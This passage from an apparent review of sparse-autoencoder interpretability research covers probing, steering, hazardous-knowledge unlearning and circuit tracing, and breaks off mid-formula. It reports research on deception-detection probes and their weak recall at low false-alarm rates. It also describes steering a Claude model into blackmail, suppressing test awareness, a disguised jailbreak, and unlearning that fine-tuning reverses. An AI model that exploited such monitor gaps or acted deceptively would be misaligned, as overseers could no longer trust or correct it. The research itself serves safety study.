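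This is a real exception, since Goodfire used strong baselines and tested a change of data that mattered in practice. Goodfire suggested several possible reasons. The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in earlier studies, and the dictionary was smaller relative to the model. The detector also labelled tokens instead of whole prompts, and much of the text was Japanese. On synthetic data, SAE probes had no advantage in English alone. A smaller model fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes on one measure and beat them on another, so the result favours SAEs over other probes but not over every alternative. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in interpretability.

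These results do not necessarily contradict one another. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that the studies differed in their models, latents, classifiers and baselines, and warns against attributing every disagreement to pooling. But the SAE advantage shrank when researchers added a better baseline to the same experiment, which is stronger evidence than any comparison between studies. Goodfire's result needs to be replicated on other tasks with large shifts before it can support a general rule.

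### Deception

Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research also found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. Apollo's linear probe is a demanding baseline. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced it on Llama 3.3 70B, in a test where the model plays a role. The probe's AUC was 0.963, and at a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 86.7% of deceptive responses.

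It is less clear that probes like this detect deception itself. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), linear probes on four Gemma 3 models reached an AUC above 0.98 within the first fifth of the layers. This early signal raised the concern that the probes might be detecting the system prompt, the text that tells a model how to behave, rather than the deception that followed, so the researchers excluded the early layers when choosing probes. Olah's dog example illustrates the same problem, since a probe can succeed by detecting something that merely occurs alongside the concept.

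Linear probes beat SAEs at detecting deception, but even a probe with a high AUC can miss many cases at the low false-alarm rates a real monitor would need. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested linear probes on records of AI agents working with tools. The probe for falsified information had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases at a threshold with a 2% false-alarm rate on neutral turns, and only 18.9% at 1%. Even at the 1% rate, a system with a million neutral turns a day would produce 10,000 false alarms daily.

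Linear probes are still attractive because they reuse activations the model has already computed. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic used them to detect harmful content with less compute. The probes score text as the model writes it and average over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd activation does not flag a whole answer.

### Finding flaws in datasets

The main advantage of SAE probes was that people could interpret them. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmful prompts in their data were all instructions, while the harmless ones included questions. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before running the main comparison. These corrections probably helped the linear probe too, so the published comparison may understate the SAEs' contribution.

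Bricken and colleagues found a similar flaw in their synthetic biology prompts. A latent for the formatting of academic papers counted strongly towards "harmless" in the SAE classifier, because most prompts with such formatting were harmless. They took 300 harmful prompts and added text that activated this latent. Both the SAE classifier and the raw-activation classifier then rated nearly all of them harmless. Text chosen by inspecting the raw-activation classifier had much less effect. Inspecting the SAE classifier therefore revealed a weakness in the raw-activation classifier too.

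Kantamneni and colleagues found two more flawed datasets. One was for telling human writing from ChatGPT's, and a latent for full stops achieved an AUC of 0.82 on it. The AI texts usually ended in a full stop, and the human ones more often in a space. The other was CoLA, a widely used collection of sentences that people have labelled as grammatical or not. A latent that fired on ungrammatical text often did not match the labels, and many of the mismatched sentences looked ungrammatical. The team asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from a quarter of the labels.

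On those disputed sentences, the single latent did much better than a linear probe. Over all the sentences, the two were about equally accurate by the models' verdicts, so the latent must have done worse on the sentences whose labels were right. Its advantage on the disputed sentences is therefore less impressive than it sounds, since a classifier that learns the labels less closely will also learn fewer of their mistakes.

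The team then found both flaws without an SAE. They ran the linear probe for AI writing over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and saw that it responded most to punctuation. For CoLA, they read the sentences where the linear probe disagreed with the labels. In both cases, though, the SAE had found the flaw first. A linear probe also gives only one direction to inspect, so the first accidental correlation may obscure a second or third, whereas an SAE probe lists them separately. These experiments support the view that SAEs are convenient for checking data, but they don't show that SAEs find flaws other methods can't.

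Readability can also be useful in the detector itself. The toxicity detector in *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses latents that fire more often on toxic text, so a person can trace each warning to a latent, a layer and a token. A moderator who must justify decisions might prefer such a detector even if it is somewhat less accurate.

### Why the SAE probes lost

Smith and colleagues offered four possible explanations and guessed that several were true at once. Two concern flaws in the SAE. It may have learned the relevant concepts in a distorted form, or its dictionary may lack some of them. Better training could fix both flaws.

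Experiments with known features support this view. Linear probes that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on their synthetic benchmark averaged an F1 score of 0.974 on the most common features, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. Every concept in this benchmark is a direction and every label is correct, so vague concepts and bad labels cannot explain the gap.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, traced the fault to a particular part of the SAE. They began with a case where a linear probe should fail. Suppose we want to detect feature 1 in the earlier example of three features that share two dimensions. Every training example contains either features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3, which give the activations (0.5, 0.87) and (−1, 0) respectively. The natural linear probe puts its boundary halfway between these points. If features 1 and 3 then occur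 together for the first time, the activation is (0.5, −0.87), which lies exactly on the boundary, so the probe cannot classify it. A method that looks for the sparsest combination of the three directions would recover features 1 and 3 correctly.

In larger artificial examples, Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave such a method the true directions, and it identified the target feature in new combinations about 97% of the time. With an SAE's dictionary instead, it did little better than the SAE's own encoder, so the learned directions were the main problem. A classical dictionary-learning method worked better, and with up to 500 features it beat linear probes (92% against 83% accuracy), but it also failed with thousands of features.

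They then tried this older method on eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B. Its average accuracy was 95.79%, compared with 95.62% for linear probes and 94.63% for SAE probes. A better dictionary can remove the SAE's disadvantage, but a gain of 0.17 percentage points over a linear probe would rarely justify the extra work. These tasks used familiar kinds of data, not the new combinations where the method should help most.

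Another of DeepMind's explanations is that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few things the model represents, or may depend on the judgement of whoever wrote the labels. Smith and colleagues saw a difficulty with the second possibility, because a linear probe trained on those labels also worked on data from other sources. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) strengthens that objection. In 12 models, 100 labelled examples of each class were enough to find a direction that also worked on three other benchmarks.

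That work also casts doubt on there being a single feature for harmful intent. The direction found at the last token was nearly at right angles to the one found by pooling over the whole prompt, and removing the first left the second almost intact. Several signals may therefore each be enough to detect harmful requests, and a linear probe can combine them. If so, an SAE without a latent for harmful intent may be an accurate description of the model. This would support the claim that SAEs find real units, but it would also limit their usefulness, because those units would not include the properties people most want to detect.

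The remaining explanation is that the test rested on a faulty assumption, that a probe limited to a few latents would rely on real signals rather than accidental ones. An SAE can have a clean latent for an accidental signal such as question marks, and sparsity does not stop a probe from using it. Fomin's results support this explanation. Between 28% and 44% of the most important latents owed their predictive value to particular datasets. A classifier also identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy using latents, compared with 89% using raw activations.

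If this explanation is right, even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledged that possibility, and Smith and colleagues wrote that they had become less sure of their original argument. The probing results are therefore weak evidence about whether latents correspond to real features, but much stronger evidence about usefulness, because linear probes needed less compute and usually worked better for people with labelled examples. Smith and colleagues said their own experiment would not have been enough to make them deprioritise SAE research. Other teams' negative results, including some on steering models and removing knowledge from them, also influenced their decision.

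## Changing behaviour: steering and removing knowledge

A latent that is a mediocre detector might still be a good way to control a model. Templeton and colleagues used a single latent to make Claude 3 Sonnet describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, but they barely compared this kind of steering with simpler methods. From late 2024, other researchers made that comparison on tasks such as getting a model to mention a topic and removing its knowledge of biological weapons.

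### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared more than a dozen methods on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It tested 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. The concepts came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that supposedly represented it. Unlike SAEs, some methods needed labelled examples. For each concept, these were 72 responses containing it, written by a language model, and 72 ordinary responses from the model to be steered. The examples cost less than a cent per concept, so SAEs saved very little money here by not needing labels.

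In the detection test, each method scored new texts for the presence of the concept, and the team measured the AUC. In the steering test, the model answered everyday instructions while the method pushed it towards the concept. The team tried 14 strengths on five instructions and used the best one on five others. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, for relating to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

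score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

which is 0 if any of the three is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give examples of answers scored this way. With a latent for alcohol turned up, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. It lost a point for fluency and scored 1.5. With a latent for China turned up, it answered a question about what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, and scored 0.

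The simplest baseline that works on activations is difference of means, which Anthropic staff later used to suppress a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being tested:

v = (mean of x over texts with the concept) − (mean of x over texts without it)

The average results over both models were:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
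| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA trains a small set of extra weights. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction for detection and steering at once.

Prompting had an advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions. But SAEs also lost by a modest margin to difference of means, which did better on about 59% of concepts. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE, so a direction that detects a concept may do little to produce it. Similarly, using labelled examples to choose the SAE latent greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

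Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels explained part of the SAEs' low scores. The labels came from an automatic process that often names single words and misses more abstract meanings. When a label was wrong, the test scored the latent on a concept it did not represent, while the other methods could still learn that concept from the examples.

### Choosing the right latents

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that much of the gap came from choosing the wrong latents. People usually describe a latent by the text that activates it, but that text may not show how the latent affects the output. The paper therefore distinguished input features, which mainly detect patterns in the text, from output features, which have a clear effect on what the model writes.

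To tell them apart, they first listed the 20 tokens that a latent's direction most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they turned the latent far up while the model read the words "In my experience," and looked at the listed token that the model then ranked highest. If that token has rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens and probability p, they calculated

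P = (1 − r/V)p

with and without steering, and took the difference.

One latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near 0. Steering with it at moderate strength had no visible effect on the topic, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Steering with a latent in layer 22, which had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, made the model write sensible sentences about hair. Input features were most common in early layers and output features in late ones, and few latents scored highly on both.

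Many latents do not have the effect that their descriptions predict, which counts against the claim that SAEs find a network's units. A latent could still be a real unit that detects something for later layers to use, but a description of its input would then be an incomplete explanation because it leaves out the latent's effect.

When Arad and colleagues reran AxBench on Gemma 2 9B using only the latents with an output score of at least 0.1, the average steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. They reported a two- to threefold improvement, but that figure compares their filtered results with the original AxBench scores of 0.191 and 0.140. The filtered scores were 1.9 and 1.2 times those from their own unfiltered run.

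Their unfiltered scores were probably higher than the original ones partly because they used a different judge and averaged the ratings in a different order. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings and then averages the results, whereas they first averaged each rating over five answers. Suppose one fluent answer contains the concept but ignores the instruction, and another follows the instruction but lacks the concept. Under AxBench's method, both answers score 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.2.

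Filtering also removes concepts from the test. Better latents for other concepts don't help someone who wants to steer towards a particular one. Even with filtering, SAEs scored about half as well as prompting.

Jørgensen and Hansen got SAEs close to the LoRA score on Gemma 2 9B by matching latents to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept up to 50 of the best matches from each site. This method needs labelled data, so it gives up the main attraction of SAEs, and it again leaves out concepts without a good latent. Prompting still worked better, and the method did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

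### Whether readable latents steer better

*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAEs with more readable latents are also better for steering. If they were, researchers could improve both at once. The paper compared 90 SAEs of five designs on three language models, scoring readability with automated descriptions and steering with the AxBench method. The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.298, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship, so the more readable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs.

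They then selected latents by how much turning each one up changed the model's confidence in its next token:

Δ = ln p(normal) − ln p(steered),

where p is the probability of the likeliest token. They kept latents with large changes in either direction. The average steering score rose from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on the 9B model. Wang and colleagues put the gain over selection by output score at 52.52%. That figure is the difference between two percentage improvements over unselected latents. Their average scores imply a direct gain of about 30%. They also tried several groups of latents and kept the best for each SAE, which probably raises the result further.

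Among the selected latents, τ was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. Readability therefore barely helps predict which SAE has the best latents for steering. This is unsurprising for a readability score based only on when latents fire, because Arad and colleagues rarely found input and output features in the same latent.

Researchers at Anthropic looked for the missing information in a latent's connections to later latents. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) describes two latents that fired on the word "green" and promoted green-related words. When the model was asked about the colour of grass, suppressing one latent changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The ineffective latent connected mainly to later latents for the hexadecimal codes programmers use for colours. The team predicted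 that it would matter when the model was asked for green's code, and suppressing it during that question changed the answer to the code for blue.

They then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar latents, only one of which could change the model's answer, and asked it to rank them. A score of 0 meant it always ranked the right latent first, and guessing would give 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 with only the texts that activated each latent, 0.381 with the connections added, and 0.355 with the words each latent promotes added as well. The team called this small gain on ten groups preliminary.

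The same note gives an example more relevant to safety. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises a well-known blackmail scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Of several latents related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Turning up that latent made the model commit blackmail, while turning up any of the others did not. This is encouraging because the connections pointed to the right latent, but it is a single case.

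### Removing hazardous knowledge

Steering can also suppress knowledge that developers want a model to lose. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this on two small Gemma models, using 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Because guessing gets about one answer in four right, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options, which left 172 for the older model.

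One latent in that model responded to text about natural selection. It was active on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, which the model answered correctly with over 99% confidence. Setting the latent to zero made no difference. Setting it to about −20 wherever it fired made the model equally confident in a wrong answer and had little effect on its predictions for ordinary text.

Other latents may carry the same information, which would explain why zeroing one was not enough. But a large negative value could also work by disrupting the model. To check, the team pushed the activations in random directions at the same tokens. In the newer model, this was much less effective than using the latents' own directions. In the older model it worked about as well, so the latents there may have contributed little beyond identifying which tokens to intervene on.

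With 10 or more latents, the method removed about as many correct answers as RMU, an existing technique that fine-tunes a model to distort its activations on hazardous text. SAEs damaged the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography more than RMU did, but raised the loss on ordinary web text less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the intervention method would have to change considerably.

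Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, changed the intervention to suppress the chosen latents only if the share of a prompt's tokens on which any of them fires exceeds a threshold. A stray activation in a harmless prompt therefore does not trigger suppression. They tuned each method to keep at least 99% of the model's accuracy on unrelated questions. On the hazardous questions, Gemma 2 2B scored 29.6% under their method, close to guessing, compared with 50.0% under RMU and 59.2% under the earlier SAE method.

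This is a large improvement, but much of it comes from deciding when to intervene. That is a detection problem, and linear probes usually detect known concepts better than SAEs do. A linear probe that blocks suspicious prompts would be a natural baseline, but the published comparison covers only the earlier SAE method and methods that change the model's weights. The new method can also intervene on ordinary text, because Muhamed and colleagues set the threshold at a level that 5% of their ordinary reference texts exceed.

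Both SAE methods leave the knowledge in the weights, so they help only when the developer controls how people run the model. *CRISP* (2025) instead uses SAEs to make a lasting change to the model, and reports better results than leading methods on two hazardous subjects. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) tested how lasting such changes are on 18 concepts. After CRISP or RMU had supposedly erased a concept, the researchers fine-tuned the model on related paragraphs that did not contain the test answers. Accuracy recovered after both methods, which indicates that they had suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

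### Keeping regular expressions out of code

The best-known success for SAEs in this area is preventing a model from using regular expressions, compact formulas that programmers use to search text. Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *sieve coding*, tried to stop Llama 3.1 8B from using them in Python code. They trained SAEs for three layers on a billion tokens of code and related instructions, which took about nine hours on one high-end processor. With few labelled examples, suppressing the relevant latents prevented regular expressions better than the baselines did, with fewer side effects on the rest of the code.

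The result shows that SAEs can beat simpler methods when labels are scarce. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind still counted it among successes in "somewhat niche or contrived settings", because a regular expression is a simple concept that an SAE probably captures easily. Labels were also scarce only because nobody had made the effort to produce them. A language model could easily write many examples, and an ordinary program can recognise a regular expression, delete it and have the model try again. These methods would not work as easily for deception, because reliable examples are much harder to obtain.

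DeepMind saw other promising signs, including the removal of concepts from image generators. But Smith and colleagues thought that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs outperform other methods.

### Whether better reconstruction helps

Most work on SAE design had aimed to improve reconstruction for a given number of active latents. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs that do better on this also do better on other measures. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures, including reconstruction, automated descriptions, absorption and the removal of hazardous knowledge. In one of the new tests, a classifier learns to recognise professions from data in which profession and gender are correlated. The researchers then delete about 20 latents related to gender and check whether the classifier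 gets better at recognising professions.

Among reasonably good designs, better reconstruction did not reliably predict better results on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations somewhat worse than TopK and BatchTopK but did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. Reconstruction was still relevant, because the original ReLU design had the worst reconstruction and also did poorly on most other measures.

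Increasing dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000 latents also had mixed effects. It improved reconstruction and automated descriptions, but for most designs it made absorption worse and concepts harder to remove cleanly. Matryoshka SAEs mostly avoided these problems. Researchers who judged progress by the standard measures could therefore have made their SAEs worse for some purposes without noticing.

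These rankings have limits. Matryoshka SAEs had an advantage at removing gender from the classifier in Gemma 2 2B, but not in the much smaller Pythia 160M, and only one set of questions was suitable for testing the removal of knowledge. SAEBench also mainly compares SAEs with one another. On several of its tasks, simpler methods beat all the SAEs, so a higher-ranked SAE may still not be worth using.

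### How far the results generalise

Most of these experiments used Gemma 2 models with no more than 9 billion weights, and many relied on the same Gemma Scope dictionaries. Results on larger models might be less favourable to SAEs. In AxBench, the 9B model followed prompts better than the 2B model, raising the average score for prompting from 0.71 to 1.07, while the score for steering with SAE latents stayed at about 0.17.

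As in the probing studies, researchers had already identified the target in each test, so they could write a prompt or collect examples, which favours the baselines. Even then, prompting may be a poor substitute for steering when the information in the prompt affects the result. For example, telling a model that it is not being tested may make it respond as if it is. Steering is clearly useful in such cases, but the direction need not come from an SAE.

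Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage and doubt that it will be much use in products. They see more value in it for research, because turning up a latent can test whether its description is right.

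## Tracing how a model computes an answer

Steering can test the description of a single latent, but the claim about mechanism concerns the way many parts combine to produce a behaviour. There was little evidence for that claim in 2023. The strongest later evidence came from Anthropic, which in March 2025 published a method for tracing how a model arrives at a single answer, along with case studies of its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

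### From transcoders to attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built their method on transcoders, which here predict the output of an MLP from its input. In their cross-layer version, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ)x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)a(1) + D(2→ℓ)a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)a(ℓ)

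Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) contains the latent values at that layer, ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output, and E and D are learned matrices. Training minimises the squared prediction error, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million latents, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

A cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can write to many layers, gives shorter explanations than transcoders trained separately for each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder replaced with latents in the first layer. However, the cross-layer transcoder can hide steps the model takes. In the same example, the separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other, but the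 cross-layer transcoder did not.

The team builds a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's predictions for the output of every MLP. Errors build up from layer to layer, so for each prompt they study, they add back the difference between each MLP's real and predicted output as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens, and the scaling factors that keep activations to a manageable size. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

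Freezing these parts makes every direct influence between latents a multiplication. The input to latent t is

hₜ = a₁w₁ₜ + a₂w₂ₜ + a₃w₃ₜ + …,

where aₛ is the strength of an earlier latent s and wₛₜ is the weight of its connection to t. Tokens and error terms add their own contributions. In an invented example, a "Dallas" latent with strength 2 and a connection of 1.5 adds 3.0 to the input of a "Texas" latent, a "state" latent adds 0.5, and an error term subtracts 0.4, for a total of 3.1. Each contribution becomes an arrow in a diagram called an attribution graph. If the two latents are on different tokens, the 1.5 depends partly on how strongly attention links those tokens, which the graph takes as given.

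Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the team prunes the graph. They ignore the signs of the arrows, scale those entering each node to sum to 1, and put the results in a matrix A. The matrix

B = A + A² + A³ + …

then adds up the influence of one node on another along paths of every length. If "Dallas" supplies 60% of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies half of the input to "say Austin", that path counts for 0.3. Keeping only the most influential nodes and arrows typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the arrows, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers group the remaining latents by hand where they seem to play the same role.

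An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the team changes a group of latents in the original model, usually by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, and checks whether other latents and the output change as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues point out that part of this test is nearly guaranteed to succeed. Suppose the graph shows A promoting B, B promoting C, and C promoting a word. Suppressing A will lower B almost automatically, because the experiment repeats the arithmetic that produced the arrow from A to B, so the useful check is whether C and the word change too.

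### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* whether the model first works out that the state is Texas or has memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The attribution graph contained both routes. In the first, latents for Dallas promoted latents for Texas, while latents for the word "capital" promoted latents for saying the name of a capital. Both groups then promoted latents for saying "Austin". The second route connected Dallas directly to Austin.

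If the model relies on the two-step route, suppressing one branch should leave the other mostly intact. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but hardly affected those for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" latents weakened the latents for saying a capital but hardly affected the Texas latents. When the latents for saying a capital were themselves suppressed, the model gave answers that were not capitals. Lindsey and colleagues had labelled and grouped the latents before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust the groups to suit the results.

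The most convincing experiment changed the intermediate step. The team ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph with latents for California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas latents and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

A memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain the answer "Sacramento", because the prompt still contained "Dallas". The earlier experiments showed that the answer also depends on the latents for saying a capital, which is evidence against the California latents promoting "Sacramento" whatever the question. The swap alone could not rule that out. Together, the experiments are good evidence that Haiku combines the state with the request for a capital, but they don't show how much of the normal answer comes from this route and how much from the memorised shortcut.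 Swaps to places other than US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention, which may mean that those places fit the mechanism less well.

### Rhymes, sums and invented reasoning

Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before it writes the line, though the team had expected it to choose the rhyming word only when it reached the end. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break before the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" there made the model end the line with "habit" instead, while the same change at other tokens had no effect on the last word. In a random sample of 25 poems, the team switched on latents for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. The random sample makes this better evidence than a single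 couplet. It shows that the model can use a planned word, but not how often it plans without intervention. The team found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

Addition gives a clearer view because researchers can check what a latent does on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For 36 + 59, one pathway in Haiku produced an estimate near 92. Another used a latent for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which set the last digit to 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku wrote that it had used the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But the team found the same rough and exact pathways when the question came in this form. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them by a separate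 process.

Suppressing the latents for the final 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warned against overinterpreting the first result.

The 6-plus-9 latent was also active outside arithmetic, on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the model predicted the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing that latent with one for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The researchers' description of the latent, based on sums, correctly predicted its effect in a bibliography, the sort of check *Zoom In* called for. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier studied neurons and found that language models add with a collection of rough rules, so this account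 does not depend on transcoders alone.

In another case, the team gave Haiku a calculation that required the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute unaided, and told it that a person had got the answer 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards, divided 4 by 5, and presented 0.8 as the cosine. Changing the suggested answer changed the invented cosine to match. When the calculation required the square root of 0.64 instead, the model computed it correctly whatever answer was suggested. The graph showed where the false 0.8 came from, but not why the model used the hint, because that depended on attention.

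Not every prediction succeeded. Haiku appears to decline questions about people by default, unless latents for a familiar name suppress the latents that represent being unable to answer. Switching on the "known answer" latents made it name a sport for Michael Batkin, an invented person. But switching on the "unknown name" latents did not make it refuse a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan.

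### What the graphs leave out

The uncorrected replacement model shows roughly how much the transcoder misses. The best such replacement for an 18-layer Anthropic research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text. The reconstruction error was about 11.5% for this model and 21.7% for Haiku, the subject of the case studies.

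The team also tested the arrows more systematically by switching off every latent in the graph, across 20 prompts, and comparing the effects on later latents with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means identical orderings. Part of that agreement probably comes from direct connections, where the method nearly guarantees it. A broader test applied the same disturbance to the original model and the corrected replacement model. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders were slightly less faithful on this test, even though they reconstructed activations better.

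A more basic gap is that the graphs do not explain attention. After the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but omits the interesting step, which is why the model attended to that word. When Haiku chose 1945 from a list of dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph showed it copying the letter B from the correct option but not how it identified that option as correct. Researchers had explained the first kind of behaviour in small models years earlier, so Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that their method could look like a step backwards for that behaviour.

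Tracing can also fail on unusual text. In one attempted jailbreak, the user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace what had led the model to refuse.

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is an impression, not a measured success rate, and they chose the prompts themselves. They called the successes they published a biased sample and said that even these captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

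The interventions also favored the researchers' hypotheses. The researchers used strong interventions, and they often tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. These choices are reasonable for testing whether a pathway exists, but they make it hard to say how much the pathway matters when the model runs normally.

### What one traced prompt proves about the model

Successful interventions show that certain groups of latents affect the answer to a particular prompt roughly as the researchers described, but not that the description is complete. In the Dallas case, for example, the account that passed the tests includes a second route to the same answer.

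One good example can show that a mechanism exists in a model, such as Haiku recalling a fact in two steps or planning a rhyme. Researchers can learn how often the model uses that mechanism only by tracing many prompts. Their tools make this difficult because the same mechanism may look different from one prompt to the next. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent active on all of them, although many latents promote that word. When the team asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 latents they had judged multilingual were active in all three languages, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

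Failing to find a mechanism proves much less than finding one. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that finding nothing wrong with a model using their methods would be only modest evidence that it was safe, because they could easily have missed a problem. They traced some of the behaviour of a model that colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal, but they knew about the goal in advance.

This is clear progress on the claim about mechanism by the standard of *Zoom In*. Researchers used the descriptions to make predictions, some about text quite unlike the examples behind those descriptions, and most of the reported predictions were correct. But researchers chose the prompts largely because the method worked on them, so the results don't show what share of a large model's behaviour the method could explain.

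### Outside tools and benchmarks

Anthropic released an open-source library that two of its research fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed for making attribution graphs of public models. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes how the library works with the website Neuronpedia, where people can trace circuits without writing code. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (August 2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode presented replications and extensions of the method. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire tried the method on a mechanism that researchers already understood, which is a useful check because they know what a correct graph should contain.

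Neuronpedia reports a project by Giuseppe Birardi that aims to reduce the manual work by automatically grouping latents according to how they respond to a set of prompts. On prompts about US state capitals, its groups were easier to interpret than those made by comparing the latents' directions. The method may make graphs quicker to read, but it was tested on the same kind of question as Anthropic's introductory example.

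A benchmark gives a better idea of whether methods work beyond hand-picked cases. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared methods on completing sentences with the right name, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. In the first part of the benchmark, a circuit is a set of connections between components such as attention heads and MLPs. The team leaves the circuit alone and gives the rest of the model the activations it would have had on a different input. They then calculate

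faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) ÷ (m(model) − m(empty)),

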